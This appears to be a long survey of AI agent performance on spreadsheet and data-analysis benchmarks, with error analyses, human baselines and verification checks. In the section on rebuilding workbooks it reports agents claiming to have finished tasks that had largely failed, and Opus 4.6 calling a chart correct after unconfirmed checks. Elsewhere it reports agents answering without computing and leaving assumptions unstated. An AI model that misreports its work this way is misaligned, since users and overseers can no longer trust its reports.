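Other people will reuse the file too. If the app raises its commission to 18%, someone will change Assumptions!B3 and expect the profit to change with it. An agent that writes `=B1*0.15` in Forecast!B2 gets the right answer today, $18,000, but the cell will still show $18,000 after the commission goes up, with no warning that it is wrong.

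### Short tasks from Excel forums

*SpreadsheetBench* (2024), by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, contains 912 questions from Excel forums, such as how to extract part of the text from every cell in a column. Each question comes with about three versions of the file, so that a solution tailored to one version fails on the others.

Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. According to *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o got at most 18% of the questions right, and Microsoft's Copilot Agent Mode reached 58% in September 2025. The benchmark's website now lists a top score of 70% on the full set.

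Most recent results are for SpreadsheetBench Verified, a smaller set of 400 questions with clearer answers. Shortcut (2025), which sells a spreadsheet agent, helped select the questions and then ran its own product on each one four times. The product answered 86% of the questions correctly on an average run, and 98% correctly at least once in four attempts. So it could answer nearly all the questions, but couldn't be relied on to do so the first time.

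Sigurðarson's *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (July 2026) reported 91% for an agent using Claude Sonnet 5. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* describes an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 that missed 30 of the 400 tasks. The company considers 19 of those misses debatable because its agent gave a defensible answer that differed from the reference. It proposed 21 corrections to the benchmark, and the maintainers accepted four. The company has an interest in the outcome, but when scores are this high, a few bad reference answers can change the ranking.

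### What SpreadsheetBench 2 tests

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 tasks from financial work, which are larger than forum questions, usually about one formula or one column. The tasks average 11.8 sheets per file and 594 cells to change. Twenty finance professionals helped prepare them from company reports and other business data, and the work took more than 1,500 hours.

In a template task, the agent fills in blanks, usually on a single sheet. In a financial modelling task, it completes a model that has, on average, 15 sheets and 1,165 cells to change. In a debugging task, it gets a workbook with planted errors and general instructions to audit and fix it, but isn't told where the errors are. In the remaining tasks, it makes charts.

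Eight models worked as agents, with up to 50 steps each. They could run Python and other commands, and a viewing tool showed them both the formulas and the calculated values. The team scored the finished workbooks in two ways:

- The cell score is the share of the cells needing a change that end up with the right value, averaged over the tasks.
- Task accuracy counts a task only if every cell in the file is right, including those the agent should have left alone.

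The results below are from March 2026. Chart tasks have no cell score. According to the benchmark's website, a chart counts as correct if it meets more than 70% of a checklist, which is a much easier standard.

| Task | Number | Claude Opus 4.6, cells | Claude Opus 4.6, whole tasks | GPT-5.2, cells | GPT-5.2, whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97 | 92% | 53% | 84% | 35% |
| Financial modelling | 100 | 90% | 34% | 87% | 33% |
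| Debugging | 100 | 50% | 12% | 39% | 8% |
| Charts | 24 | – | 63% | – | 46% |
| All | 321 | 77% | 35% | 70% | 27% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came third with 24% of whole tasks, and the other five models got between 7% and 17%.

### How 90% of the cells becomes a third of the workbooks

A single wrong cell fails a workbook, so it is surprising that Opus 4.6 completed as many as 34 financial models. The average financial model has 1,165 cells. If each cell had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.9^1165, which is less than 1 in 10^53. To complete 34% of the workbooks with independent errors, Opus 4.6 would have needed to get about 99.9% of the cells right.

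The errors must be concentrated in the other 66 workbooks, because the 34 finished ones had no wrong cells. Those 66 therefore had an average cell score of about 84%, which would leave roughly 180 cells wrong in a workbook of average size.

One cause of clustered errors, as in people's spreadsheets, is copying, which can spread a single wrong formula across every year of a forecast. The two scores are close to what we would see if each workbook had ten independent parts, each with a 90% chance of being right, since 0.9^10 is about 35%. This is only an illustration, because some workbooks are harder than others, which would also make errors cluster.

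Clustering of errors helps the user somewhat, since correcting one formula may repair a hundred cells. But a workbook that is 84% right is less useful than that percentage suggests, because the user doesn't know which cells are wrong and the final figure that everyone looks at depends on many other cells.

An agent can also get every required cell right and still fail because it damaged something else. In a banking workbook, Opus 4.6 had to fill in six groups of blank cells. It filled cells that other formulas needed to be empty or zero, which turned an existing percentage elsewhere in the file into an error message.

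### Where the errors came from

The team had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sort the failures of Opus 4.6 by their main cause.

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Insufficient inspection | The agent made changes before it had seen enough of the workbook |
| Wrong target | It knew what to do but did it in the wrong cells |
| Misunderstood task | It worked towards a different goal |
| Format or output | It had the right values but put them in the wrong format or an unusable file |
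| Turn limit | It used up its 50 steps |
| Other | Anything else |

The most common problems were insufficient inspection and wrong targets, and the banking model has both. The agent wrote formulas from textbook definitions, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, without checking how the workbook arranged its rows. The definitions were correct, but many of the formulas pointed to the wrong cells, and only 3 of 73 values were right.

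These causes have little to do with code that crashes. When Opus 4.6 ran into at least one error while working on a financial model, it got the whole workbook right 45% of the time, compared with 34% overall. The weaker MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one such error in 47% of these cases but completed only 9% of the workbooks.

The categories are rough, though, and some of the failures are debatable. In a financial model of Procter & Gamble, the agent had to calculate the debt-to-equity ratio. The formula in the row below counted both long-term and short-term borrowing as debt, so the agent did the same and got 0.46 for one period. The reference answer counts only long-term borrowing and gives 0.23. Analysts use both definitions, but the agent never mentioned that it had chosen one, which would have been the most useful thing to tell the user.

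Exact matching can therefore reject a defensible workbook. Two other professionals did review every task, first trying to solve it without seeing the answer, and the team rewrote or dropped ambiguous tasks. This should have removed most of the disputes, but *SpreadsheetBench 2* acknowledges that its scoring may miss some equivalent solutions.

### Finding someone else's errors

Debugging was by far the hardest kind of task. The faulty workbooks averaged 21 sheets, and one had 99. The next table gives the cell scores for ten kinds of planted error, with an example of each from the taxi workbook.

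| Error | Example | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | Profit adds the commission instead of subtracting it | 87% | 20% |
| Faulty lookup | A formula finds the fare for the wrong ride | 58% | 48% |
| Reference shifts when copied | Next year's tax formula reads the cell beside the tax rate | 57% | 32% |
| Inconsistent colour | A typed-in number is in black | 49% | 62% |
| Mixed units | Fares are in dollars and costs in thousands | 45% | 32% |
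| Faulty link between sheets | Total fares come from last year's assumptions | 44% | 44% |
| Double counting | "Other costs" already includes the commission | 40% | 57% |
| Number typed into a formula | `=B1*0.15` | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong range for an average | The average fare leaves out December | 27% | 38% |
| Visible error | Profit after tax shows #REF! | 18% | 22% |

Agents scored lowest on errors that Excel marks on the screen, so noticing an error is not the only difficulty. When someone deletes a cell, every formula that used it loses the address, and the agent has to work out which cell the formula referred to. These errors also spread to other formulas. In one of the benchmark's examples, a table of expected returns from a takeover shows #REF! in almost every forecast cell, and the cause may be several sheets away.

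Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did best on different kinds of error, with the most striking difference on wrong signs. The score for each kind is based on only some of the 100 tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

An agent that finds an error may still not fix it. In a 13-sheet model of the car repair company Monro, Opus 4.6 found all three cases of double counting but fixed only two. In the third, two lines of the balance sheet took their values from the same cells, so the same debts appeared twice. The agent grouped this error with some formulas that were only questionable and decided to fix just the clear cases. About 90% of the cells were right, but the workbook still overstated the company's debts. The benchmark oddly classifies this failure as insufficient inspection, even though the agent had found the error.

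The opposite mistake is to fix too much. In another workbook, the agent had to correct only the font colours. It began to repair formulas, skipped most of the colours, and changed a value from −0.3 to 0.3 in a cell where only the colour was wrong.

An older set of tests shows how much the kind of error matters. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) introduced FLARE, which gave about 20 chatbots from early 2025 one attempt at each of several tasks. One task was to find 12 errors planted in a profit calculation for a computer chip factory. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 and GPT-4.5 found 11, but GPT-4o mini found only two. Many models detected faulty formulas but missed a price of 50 that should have been 500.

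Another task had four errors in formulas for classifying triangles. No chatbot found either of the two formulas that returned the wrong side of the triangle, and the best score was three out of eight. The length of the wrong side is still a plausible number, whereas a profit that leaves out fixed costs breaks a rule that appears often in training data.

Thorne also asked 17 chatbots for a formula that cleans up two lists of names. Only 3 wrote one that worked, and 8 of the failed formulas made Excel display an error. An agent that can test its own formulas should catch that kind of error today.

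FLARE's overall ranking is less useful. One task is to calculate interest by the "bank method". Thorne describes this in one place as counting 30 days in every month and in another as using the actual number of days. The scoring accepts either version. The winner's total also differs between the text and the table.

### Excel products and newer models

Someone who works in Excel will probably use a product built into it. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, people tried four of these products on 30 tasks, giving each product only the instructions and the file. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15%, and none of the products beat the leading models running in the paper's own agent. Thirty tasks are too few to rank the products reliably, and the companies have probably updated them since.

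The software around a model also affects the result. The team ran the model GLM-5 on 50 tasks in four agents. Its cell scores were within four points of each other, but its task accuracy ranged from 9% to 15%.

For this reason, later scores are hard to compare with those from March. When Moonshot AI launched *Kimi K3* (2026) in July, it published its own results on *SpreadsheetBench 2*, in which K3 and Claude Fable were 0.1 points apart. *Why Kimi K3's Launch-Week Scores Need a Portability Audit* points out that those two models ran in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex. The official leaderboard only has entries from March, so it can't show how much the models of autumn 2026 have improved.

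In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), an agent receives a business scenario and source files and has to build a complete financial model of the kind that junior bankers make. It does each task twice, once by filling in a template and once from scratch. The benchmark scores the template by comparing its cells with an expert's version, and gives the model built from scratch partial credit for numbers, formulas and presentation.

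On October 20, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 76% and Gemini 4 Argon at 75%. GPT-6 Astra scored 72%. These scores include credit for partly correct workbooks, so the 77% is a poor measure of how often a whole workbook was right and isn't comparable with the 34% for Opus 4.6. Vals AI has since replaced this version with version 1.1, which uses a newer model as the judge.

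### How a correct formula gives a wrong number

Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the formula checks in models built from scratch, but only 64% of the numerical checks. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains the wrong value. If an agent's only mistake is to misread the taxi company's contract and enter a commission of 5% instead of 15%, it will pass the formula checks but fail the numerical checks that depend on the commission.

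| Formula cell | Refers to the right cells? | Correct value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fares | Yes | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Commission | Yes | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Profit before tax | Yes | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Tax | Yes | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Profit after tax | Yes | $9,000 | $18,000 |

All five formulas are right, but four of the five results are wrong, and the company's calculated profit has doubled. Running code can't prevent this because Excel has calculated everything correctly, so someone has to compare the 5% with the contract.

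The same effect explains why some kinds of financial model are harder than others. Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data, where an error usually stays in one place. It scored 70% each on discounted cash flow models, which estimate a company's value from its future income, and models of debt-financed takeovers. Both are long chains of linked calculations.

Agents have been slow to improve at getting the numbers right when they build models from scratch. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 58% of the numerical checks, Fable 5.1 passed 64%, and no agent on the list passed more than 69%. The improvement on templates was larger, from 55% to 81%. Some of the failed checks may reflect legitimate disagreement, since building from scratch requires assumptions that the expert might have made differently.

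A model that scores well at building workbooks may not score well at reading them. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page also reports results for GDP.xlsx, a benchmark of professional questions about existing workbooks. Fable 5.1 scored 23% on it, and Gemini 4 Argon led with 38%.

### Rebuilding workbooks that people made

Experts wrote the tasks in the tests above. *Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft, August 2026) instead makes tasks from ordinary files, many from the Enron collection. A program removes some of the formulas, charts, colour rules or pivot tables (summaries that group data by category) from a finished workbook. A language model then writes instructions for putting them back, and an agent has to restore the original.

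The team made 150 such tasks and wrote instructions for each at three levels of detail. With the shortest instructions, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 writing VBA (Excel's own programming language), restored the workbook perfectly in 34% of cases and scored 54% with partial credit. With Python, the same model restored only 19% perfectly. VBA has a command for creating a pivot table, while in Python the agent has to calculate the summary with one library and write it into the file with another. Even with VBA, no model scored more than 10% on pivot tables.

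Chi and colleagues found a similar benefit in specialised tools. They gave a small model separate commands for tasks such as copying a formula or deleting a row, and its score on the forum questions rose from 16% to 19% before any extra training. A model that writes these steps in plain Python can easily make mistakes, such as deleting row 5 and then using the old row numbers for the rows below it.

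Few of the mistakes in Microsoft's test were in arithmetic. Of 1,858 failed attempts with Python and the shortest instructions, 62% didn't supply the missing item or gave it the wrong shape, 26% put it in the wrong place, and only 12% had the right shape and place but wrong values.

Some of those failures would hardly bother a user. If the instructions just ask for a scatter chart of age and body mass index, a person who gets one a few columns to the right of the original would probably be satisfied. The 34% score is therefore too strict a measure of usefulness. But even when an attempt had failed almost completely, Claude models reported that they had finished the job 81% of the time, and GPT models 43% of the time.

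In one example from *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Opus 4.6 tried three times to check a chart it had made, and none of the checks confirmed that the chart was right. It then said that the file contained all four sets of data as intended. The columns overlapped, the title was wrong, and the chart met 3 of 23 requirements.

### Would people do better?

None of these benchmarks reports how often people get a whole workbook right. The professionals who reviewed *SpreadsheetBench 2* solved the tasks, but the team revised or discarded tasks when their answers differed, so their results show that the tasks are possible but don't give a human success rate.

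Powell and colleagues audited 25 working spreadsheets and found no errors in nine of them, or 36%. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 34% for Opus 4.6, because people had built those spreadsheets for their own purposes and the auditors didn't require them to match anyone else's version.

The cell scores aren't comparable with people's cell error rates either, which count only original mistakes. In the taxi workbook with the wrong commission, one cell in ten contains an original mistake and five in ten contain a wrong value, so its cell error rate would be 10% and its cell score 50%.

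Thorne gave the chatbots the two-wall problem from the laboratory studies of people. Sixteen of the 20 chatbots listed got both prices right. That is encouraging, but the models may have learned the answer, because researchers have published the problem many times since the 1990s. Thorne also checked only the final prices, while the studies of people counted errors in cells.

The lending software company Taktile (2026) reports a human baseline for a related job, entering figures from financial statements according to a lender's rules. People got about 89% of the fields right. They made typing errors, overlooked notes and applied unclear rules inconsistently. Getting 90% of the cells right is not obviously poor by human standards, though building a 15-sheet model is a different job.

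Agents differ most clearly from experts in speed. Vals AI estimates that an expert would need at least five hours to build each model in its benchmark. Fable 5.1 took about 30 minutes and cost $15.93. The benchmark doesn't measure how long the expert would then need to find the wrong inputs.

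## How reliable are agents on complete analyses of real files?

In early December 2026, the best agent on a test of 80 realistic analysis questions answered 50 of them correctly in all five attempts. Every agent could run code, but many failures began when an agent misread a term or settled too early on the wrong source, which running code does little to prevent.

### Eighty questions about real files

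A workbook task usually starts from a file that somebody has already chosen. In a complete analysis, the agent also has to find the right files, notice which exceptions apply and choose a method. Suppose the taxi company keeps three years of ride files, a price list and several memos in one folder. Answering "How much did the average fare rise last year?" takes one short calculation, but the agent first has to decide which rides count and which price column contains the fare.

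Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a benchmark for this kind of work in August 2026. *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes 80 questions from 14 fields, including health spending, river and weather data, government budgets and project schedules. For some questions, the agent must look up and total figures. For others, it must model a company's cash flow or value. The agent can run code, open web pages and view images. It submits one answer, which is marked right or wrong. The questions are private, so they are unlikely to be in models' training data.

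The leaderboard page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, shows which files two example tasks use. They are workbooks of California's spending on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. One covers 1997 to 2001 and two cover 2024, with spending on a related children's programme in a separate file. An agent comparing the two periods may therefore have to work out whether the older totals include that programme.

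In August, Claude Opus 5 solved 54% of the questions (43) on all five attempts, GPT-5.5 solved 50% (40) and Claude Fable 5 solved 49% (39). The differences are so small that the order could easily be due to chance. The announcement doesn't separate questions with faulty files from those with clean ones, so the scores measure performance on the whole analysis, not on dirty data in particular.

### What five attempts reveal

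Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked only ninth, although its average attempt was as good as Opus 5's. It succeeded on 64% of attempts (pass@1), and it solved 81% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 41% all five times (pass^5).

If Gemini had an independent 64% chance on every question, those last two figures would be very different:

- pass@5 = 1 − 0.36^5 = 99%
- pass^5 = 0.64^5 = 11%

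The difference is easier to see in whole questions.

| Result of five attempts | Expected with a 64% chance on every question | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 9 | 33 |
| Sometimes right | 71 | 32 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 15 |

Gemini solved some questions every time and failed others every time. The 15 questions it never solved account for about half of its wrong answers. On the 32 questions with mixed results, it was right in about 57% of its attempts. Someone who asks a question only once can't tell whether Gemini would solve it always, sometimes or never.

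Opus 5 also had a pass@1 of 64%, but it was much more consistent. About 84% of its correct answers were to questions it got right every time, compared with about 64% for Gemini. Even five correct answers in a row don't guarantee a sixth, because an agent that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting it right five times in a row.

By December 3, GPT-6.2 Astra led the leaderboard with a pass^5 of 62.5%. Three other models had a higher pass@1, the highest being Inkling 2 Small's 71.3%. Since GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 was at most 70.5%, at least 88% of its correct answers were to questions it got right in all five attempts.

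Inkling 2 Mini had the highest pass@5, 91.3%, reaching the reference answer at least once on 73 of the 80 questions. It therefore solved at least eight of the 15 questions that Gemini failed every time, so faulty reference answers can't explain all 15 failures.

Price is a poor guide to reliability. In August, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro each succeeded in all five attempts on 20% of the questions, but Sonnet cost $1.34 per question and MiMo cost $0.05.

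### Settling on a wrong interpretation

Artificial Analysis sorted 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models into seven failure modes, and an attempt could have more than one. In 57% of the attempts, the agent adopted a wrong source or interpretation early and kept it to the end.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the "fare" column leaves out the booking app's 15% commission, and that a memo in the taxi company's folder explains this. The user wants to know what passengers paid. An agent opens the ride file first, assumes the column shows what passengers paid, and writes its program. When it later reads the memo, it decides the memo must be about another year.

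```python
rides["fare"].sum()            # 72.25, the agent's answer
rides["fare"].sum() / 0.85     # 85.00, what passengers paid
```

The order in which an agent opens the files may explain some of the mixed results. In another attempt, the same agent might read the memo first and get $85.00.

The next table covers five of the seven failure modes. The taxi examples are invented. The percentages are shares of failed attempts across the ten models, unless a model is named.

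| Failure | Taxi example | Share of failures | Can running code help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong early interpretation | The agent takes "fare" for the full price and explains the memo away | 57% overall | Only if a result looks odd enough to make the agent reconsider |
| General assumption put above the evidence | The memo says the financial year starts in April, but the agent starts in January | Median 43%, Grok 4.5 54% | Very little |
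| Misread technical term | The agent takes "dead miles", driven without a passenger, for faulty records | Median 38%, Kimi K3 48%, Grok 4.5 23% | Very little |
| Error in modelling, scaling or totals | The agent averages 12 monthly averages, although December had three times as many rides | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 51% | Yes, but the model still chooses the formula |
| No check of the result | The agent never compares its total with the one in the annual report | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 39% | Yes, if the agent writes the check |

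The models failed in different ways. Gemini mostly followed its sources but made more calculation mistakes than most and skipped checks more often. Grok 4.5 made fewer mistakes with technical terms than most but replaced what the documents said with assumptions. Users would therefore benefit most from checking Gemini's method and Grok's faithfulness to the documents. These comparisons use shares of each model's failures, so one kind of mistake can also have a high share because the model made few of the others.

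A second study found that calculation errors are only a small part of the problem. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that involve files, databases, documents and the web. They sampled 790 wrong values that agents had submitted after looking at the data, and had three language models label the main cause of each.

| Cause | Share of wrong values |
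|---|---|
| Wrong part of the data | 40.5% |
| Misused document or web page | 26.4% |
| Failure in producing the answer, such as code that never ran | 16.4% |
| Calculation | 9.1% |

The remaining cases had other causes. The labels are rough, since the three models' estimates of the share of wrong data ranged from 32% to 46%, but calculation would not be the main problem under any of these estimates.

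The strongest models in the study were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 32% of their wrong answers, the right value had already appeared in their own tool output. For example, when Opus 5.5 had to find a region's research and development intensity, it calculated the right value from the totals but then submitted a stored average.

### Agents that don't run the code

An agent also has to use code execution to benefit from it. Sourati and colleagues told every agent to compute its answers from the data, but GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the tasks without using any tools. On KramaBench, a benchmark of messy files, that figure was 89%. GPT-5.5 scored 22% on KramaBench overall, compared with 82% for Opus 5.5, and 46% on the KramaBench tasks where it used its tools.

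This is surprising, because GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@1 on AA-AnalystAgent in August, at 66%. The software around the model probably explains much of the difference. More reasoning effort barely changed how often GPT-5.5 answered without looking at any data; at the high setting, it still did so on 78% of the KramaBench tasks. Adding a planner, a second instance of the model that split up the job and required evidence for each part, raised GPT-5.5's scores by 37 to 47 percentage points on the benchmarks where it often skipped its tools.

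The older GPT-5.4 also tended to answer without using tools, but for a different reason: its reasoning mode is off by default. With reasoning set to medium, it answered 8% of KramaBench tasks without tools, down from 24%, and its score rose from 37% to 72%.

Across all seven models, 7% of the answers given without tools were right, compared with 44% of those given with tools. The agents chose when to use their tools, so part of this gap may be due to differences between the tasks. But a chat assistant that offers code execution can still return a number without running code to calculate it.

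### Benchmarks with messier files

Agents scored very low on the first tests of multi-step analysis. In *DABstep* (2025), o4-mini answered 76% of the easy questions correctly but only 15% of the hard ones. Those results are outdated, and Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* has closed its validated ranking to new entries ahead of a second version. Three newer benchmarks are more useful for judging current agents on dirty files.

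*KRAMABENCH* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) has 104 tasks taken from published studies and reports in six fields, including archaeology and wildfire prevention. The agent gets all of a field's raw files, up to 1,556 of them, with their original faults. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies about their data, then damaged public databases to resemble it. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) spreads each task's data over spreadsheets, databases, long documents and sometimes a video, and requires a complete table as the answer.

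| Benchmark | Faults in the files | Unclear questions | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | Those in the original files | One person writes a solution, another tries the task independently, and a third clarifies the wording | Claude Opus 5.5, 82% (October 2026) |
| Data Agent Benchmark | Deliberate damage to keys, amounts and text | Reviewers reword a question until they agree on the answer | GPT-5.5, 57% (2026) |
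| DataSpace | Blanks and duplicate rows stay in | Eleven experts review the tasks and repair disputed ones | Best of six models, 66% (August 2026) |

KramaBench is one of the few benchmarks with a human score. Nine data practitioners averaged 77% under the same conditions as the agents. The best system at the time, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 56%. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 have since scored between 79% and 82%. The best agents are now about as accurate as those nine people, whose scores ranged from 58% on archaeology to 100% on biomedical research. The scoring gives partial credit for lists and for some numbers that are nearly right, so a score of 82% doesn't mean 82% of the answers were fully correct.

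Lai and colleagues also tested whether agents failed because they couldn't find the right files. Giving the agents only the necessary files raised scores by no more than 7 points, so the 2025 systems mostly failed after they had found the data.

DataSpace has stricter scoring, because one missing or extra row makes the whole answer wrong. The software around the model also made a large difference here. Accuracy varied by 15 points across five agents that used the same model.

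### What deliberate damage shows

Ma and colleagues made some faults easy to repair and others very hard. In one pair of tables, the same book is "bid_123" in one and "bref_123" in the other. In a database of government contracts, an amount may appear as 1500000, as 1.5M, in words, or as a sum of two smaller amounts. They also deleted some columns and had a language model write the values into sentences elsewhere.

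GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 57% on these questions, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 48%. No agent had a pass@5 above 70%. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt at every question, its pass@5 would have been about 99%, so here too agents fail many of the same questions every time.

No agent solved any of the three questions about patents, where dates appear in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019". The agents nearly always searched text with regular expressions, which are patterns that a program matches character by character, and their patterns missed some of the forms. In a set of cancer records, one such search went wrong in the opposite direction:

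```python
records["notes"].str.contains("MALE")        # also True for "FEMALE"
records["notes"].str.contains(r"\bMALE\b")   # True only for the whole word
```

The first line runs without error and counts every woman as a man. A language model reading one of those notes would probably not make that mistake, so the failure comes from using code.

Ma and colleagues attribute 57% of the wrong answers to faulty implementation, 31% to a faulty plan and only 11% to the wrong data. This seems to contradict Sourati and colleagues, who found that wrong data was the most common cause. The hidden values probably explain part of the difference, because they make extracting data from text much harder. But the labels also depend on which model assigns them. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, faulty implementation fell to 44% and faulty plans rose to 42%.

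Telling the agents how the data was damaged made little difference on average. Without these hints, Gemini's pass@1 fell by 4 points, while the other two agents' scores rose by 1 or 2. But hints had larger effects in some cases, both good and bad. In the contracts database, agents without hints never discovered the damaged keys, stopped sooner and gave wrong answers. On one sales question, a hint that applied only to other questions led an agent to abandon a correct answer. The one-sentence warning that helped Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 repair small tables may therefore be less useful for a whole database.

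Even a good description of the data can lower a strong agent's accuracy if the agent relies on it instead of inspecting the files. Sourati and colleagues gave agents notes on what each file contained and told them to verify the notes. The notes were seldom wrong, but on runs where they led the three strongest models to stop using tools, those models' accuracy fell from 68% to 31%.

### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

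All three benchmarks remove ambiguity before testing, but people rarely do this before asking a colleague for a number. In KramaBench, 24% of failures involved an agent that assumed a user would clarify something. No user was there to reply, so the agent failed, but in an office, asking a question might have been the best response.

Agents that can't ask for clarification should at least state their assumptions. On questions that left something unspecified, the three strongest models in the study by Sourati and colleagues stated the necessary assumptions in only 23% of runs. This fell to 8% when a planner divided the work among several agents, although the same planner made GPT-5.5 look at the data.

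Exclusions cause similar trouble even when a document spells them out. *SynthCorp* (2026), a system for building benchmarks from simulated company data, lists incomplete date or status filters among its agents' failures. In the taxi company, an agent might leave out cancelled rides, as a memo requires, but overlook a second memo about test bookings. *SynthCorp* also found that some failures were only differences in format between the agent's answer and the reference. People who see only the final database cannot work out a reliable reference answer to harder questions about a series of events.

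Even the three taxi rides have two defensible averages, $3.52 and $3.55 a mile, and a benchmark with one reference answer would count one of them as wrong. The Data Agent Benchmark would accept a reply that contained both, because a reply is scored only on whether the correct value appears in it. For the taxi company, the most useful reply would be either number with a sentence on how the agent calculated it.

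## What checks catch an agent's mistakes?

No single check catches every kind of mistake. A short program can reliably find lost or duplicated rows, but only someone who knows what the data should contain will notice a missing cost or a misread column. Human and model reviewers both overlook many errors. So far, new tools for checking an agent's work have raised users' confidence more than they have improved the accuracy of the results.

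### How many errors do people find?

The obvious safeguard is to have a person read through the agent's work. In nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the errors on average, according to Panko's 2016 summary. The rate depends heavily on the error. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 60% of the developers noticed even the simplest errors, fewer than 10% noticed the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. In another experiment, experienced users finished sooner than beginners but caught no more errors.

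Software companies have had the same problem for longer. A single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in code, so companies that use formal inspection do it in teams. The team first goes through the code together until everyone understands what each part is for. Each member then searches alone for at most about an hour, covering about 100 lines an hour, and the team combines the findings.

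Panko had people check a spreadsheet for errors. People working alone found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%, with the largest gains on the hardest errors to find. If people missed errors independently of each other, teams of three would have found 1 − 0.37^3, or 95%. So team members probably overlook many of the same errors.

Omissions are especially hard to notice because there is no wrong cell to look at. If the taxi company's forecast leaves out insurance, every formula in it can still be correct. A reviewer would have to know that insurance belongs there, and the best way to ensure that is to list the expected costs before opening the file.

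*How to Review a Spreadsheet*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, starts with the file's purpose and risks, then covers its layout, its input data, whether the results look reasonable, and finally the individual formulas. According to the guide, reviewers can become complacent because most formulas are right, and so accept a plausible one that is wrong.

The guide also recommends having someone other than the author review the work, since self-review catches only 34% to 69% of errors. But that range includes the 60% average from Panko's summary, so it doesn't prove on its own that other reviewers do better.

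All these rates come from people's work, and an agent's errors may be easier or harder to see. Thorne and Collins point out that AI may make fewer small slips but can repeat a systematic error. A reviewer who compares each formula with its neighbours would miss that error, because the neighbours would contain it too.

### Checks that a program can run

Suppose an agent has cleaned the file with the three taxi rides and calculated an average fare of $3.55 a mile. The company knows from its original records that there were three rides and that the fares came to $72.25. A few lines of Python can compare the agent's file with those facts:

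```python
assert df["fare"].between(1, 500).all()        # numbers in a sensible range
assert df["ride"].is_unique                    # no ride listed twice
assert len(df) == 3                            # row count
assert round(df["fare"].sum(), 2) == 72.25     # control total
```

The program stops with an error if any of these conditions fails. Two other checks take slightly more work. One is to double every fare and see whether the average doubles too. The other is to compare each ride with an independent source, such as the card company's list of payments.

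The table below shows the results of all six checks on three faulty versions of the file. In one, a join has listed R001 twice. In another, the agent has sorted the fares from high to low without moving the rest of each row. In the last, it has typed the average as a number instead of a formula.

| Check | R001 listed twice | Fares sorted alone | Average typed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and range | Pass | Pass | Pass |
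| Unique ride numbers | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Row count | **Fail** (4) | Pass | Pass |
| Control total | **Fail** ($90.75) | Pass | Pass |
| Doubled fares | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Card payments | **Fail** | **Fail** | Pass |
| Average shown | $3.53 | $3.71 | $3.55 |

The duplicate barely changes the average, so a reader would be unlikely to notice it, but three simple checks catch it. The sorted fares do more damage, and only the comparison with the card payments catches them. That comparison would also catch a "fare" column that left out the booking app's commission.

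The expected row count and total have to come from outside the agent's work. If the agent calculates them from its own cleaned file, the checks only compare the file with itself.

A simple row count can catch serious data loss. In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Thorne (2024) describes how Britain's contact tracing system lost about 16,000 positive Covid tests in 2020. The data had probably passed through an old Excel format that holds about 65,000 rows and cuts off the rest without an obvious warning. Counting the rows before and after would have revealed the loss.

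Changing the inputs is most useful in workbooks. ICAEW suggests setting all inputs to zero, trying extreme values, and making small changes to see whether the results change as expected. For example, raising the taxi company's commission rate would reveal that an agent had typed 15% into a formula. It wouldn't reveal that the agent had misread the contract and entered 5%, because the forecast would still respond correctly to every change.

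Ready-made auditing software, which searches a workbook for suspicious patterns, cannot replace these tests. The programs in Anderson's study caught only 27% of the planted errors.

### Recalculating the answer

A stronger check is to recalculate the result a different way. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes how the company Leni tested this on its own spreadsheet agent. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook, the spreadsheet program LibreOffice recalculates every formula, and a small model trained for the purpose compares the results with the user's request.

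The check ran on 397 tasks from SpreadsheetBench Verified, including 40 the agent had got wrong. The small model flagged eight of the 40, with no false alarms, and the agent then repaired six of the eight. Overall accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, to 91.25%.

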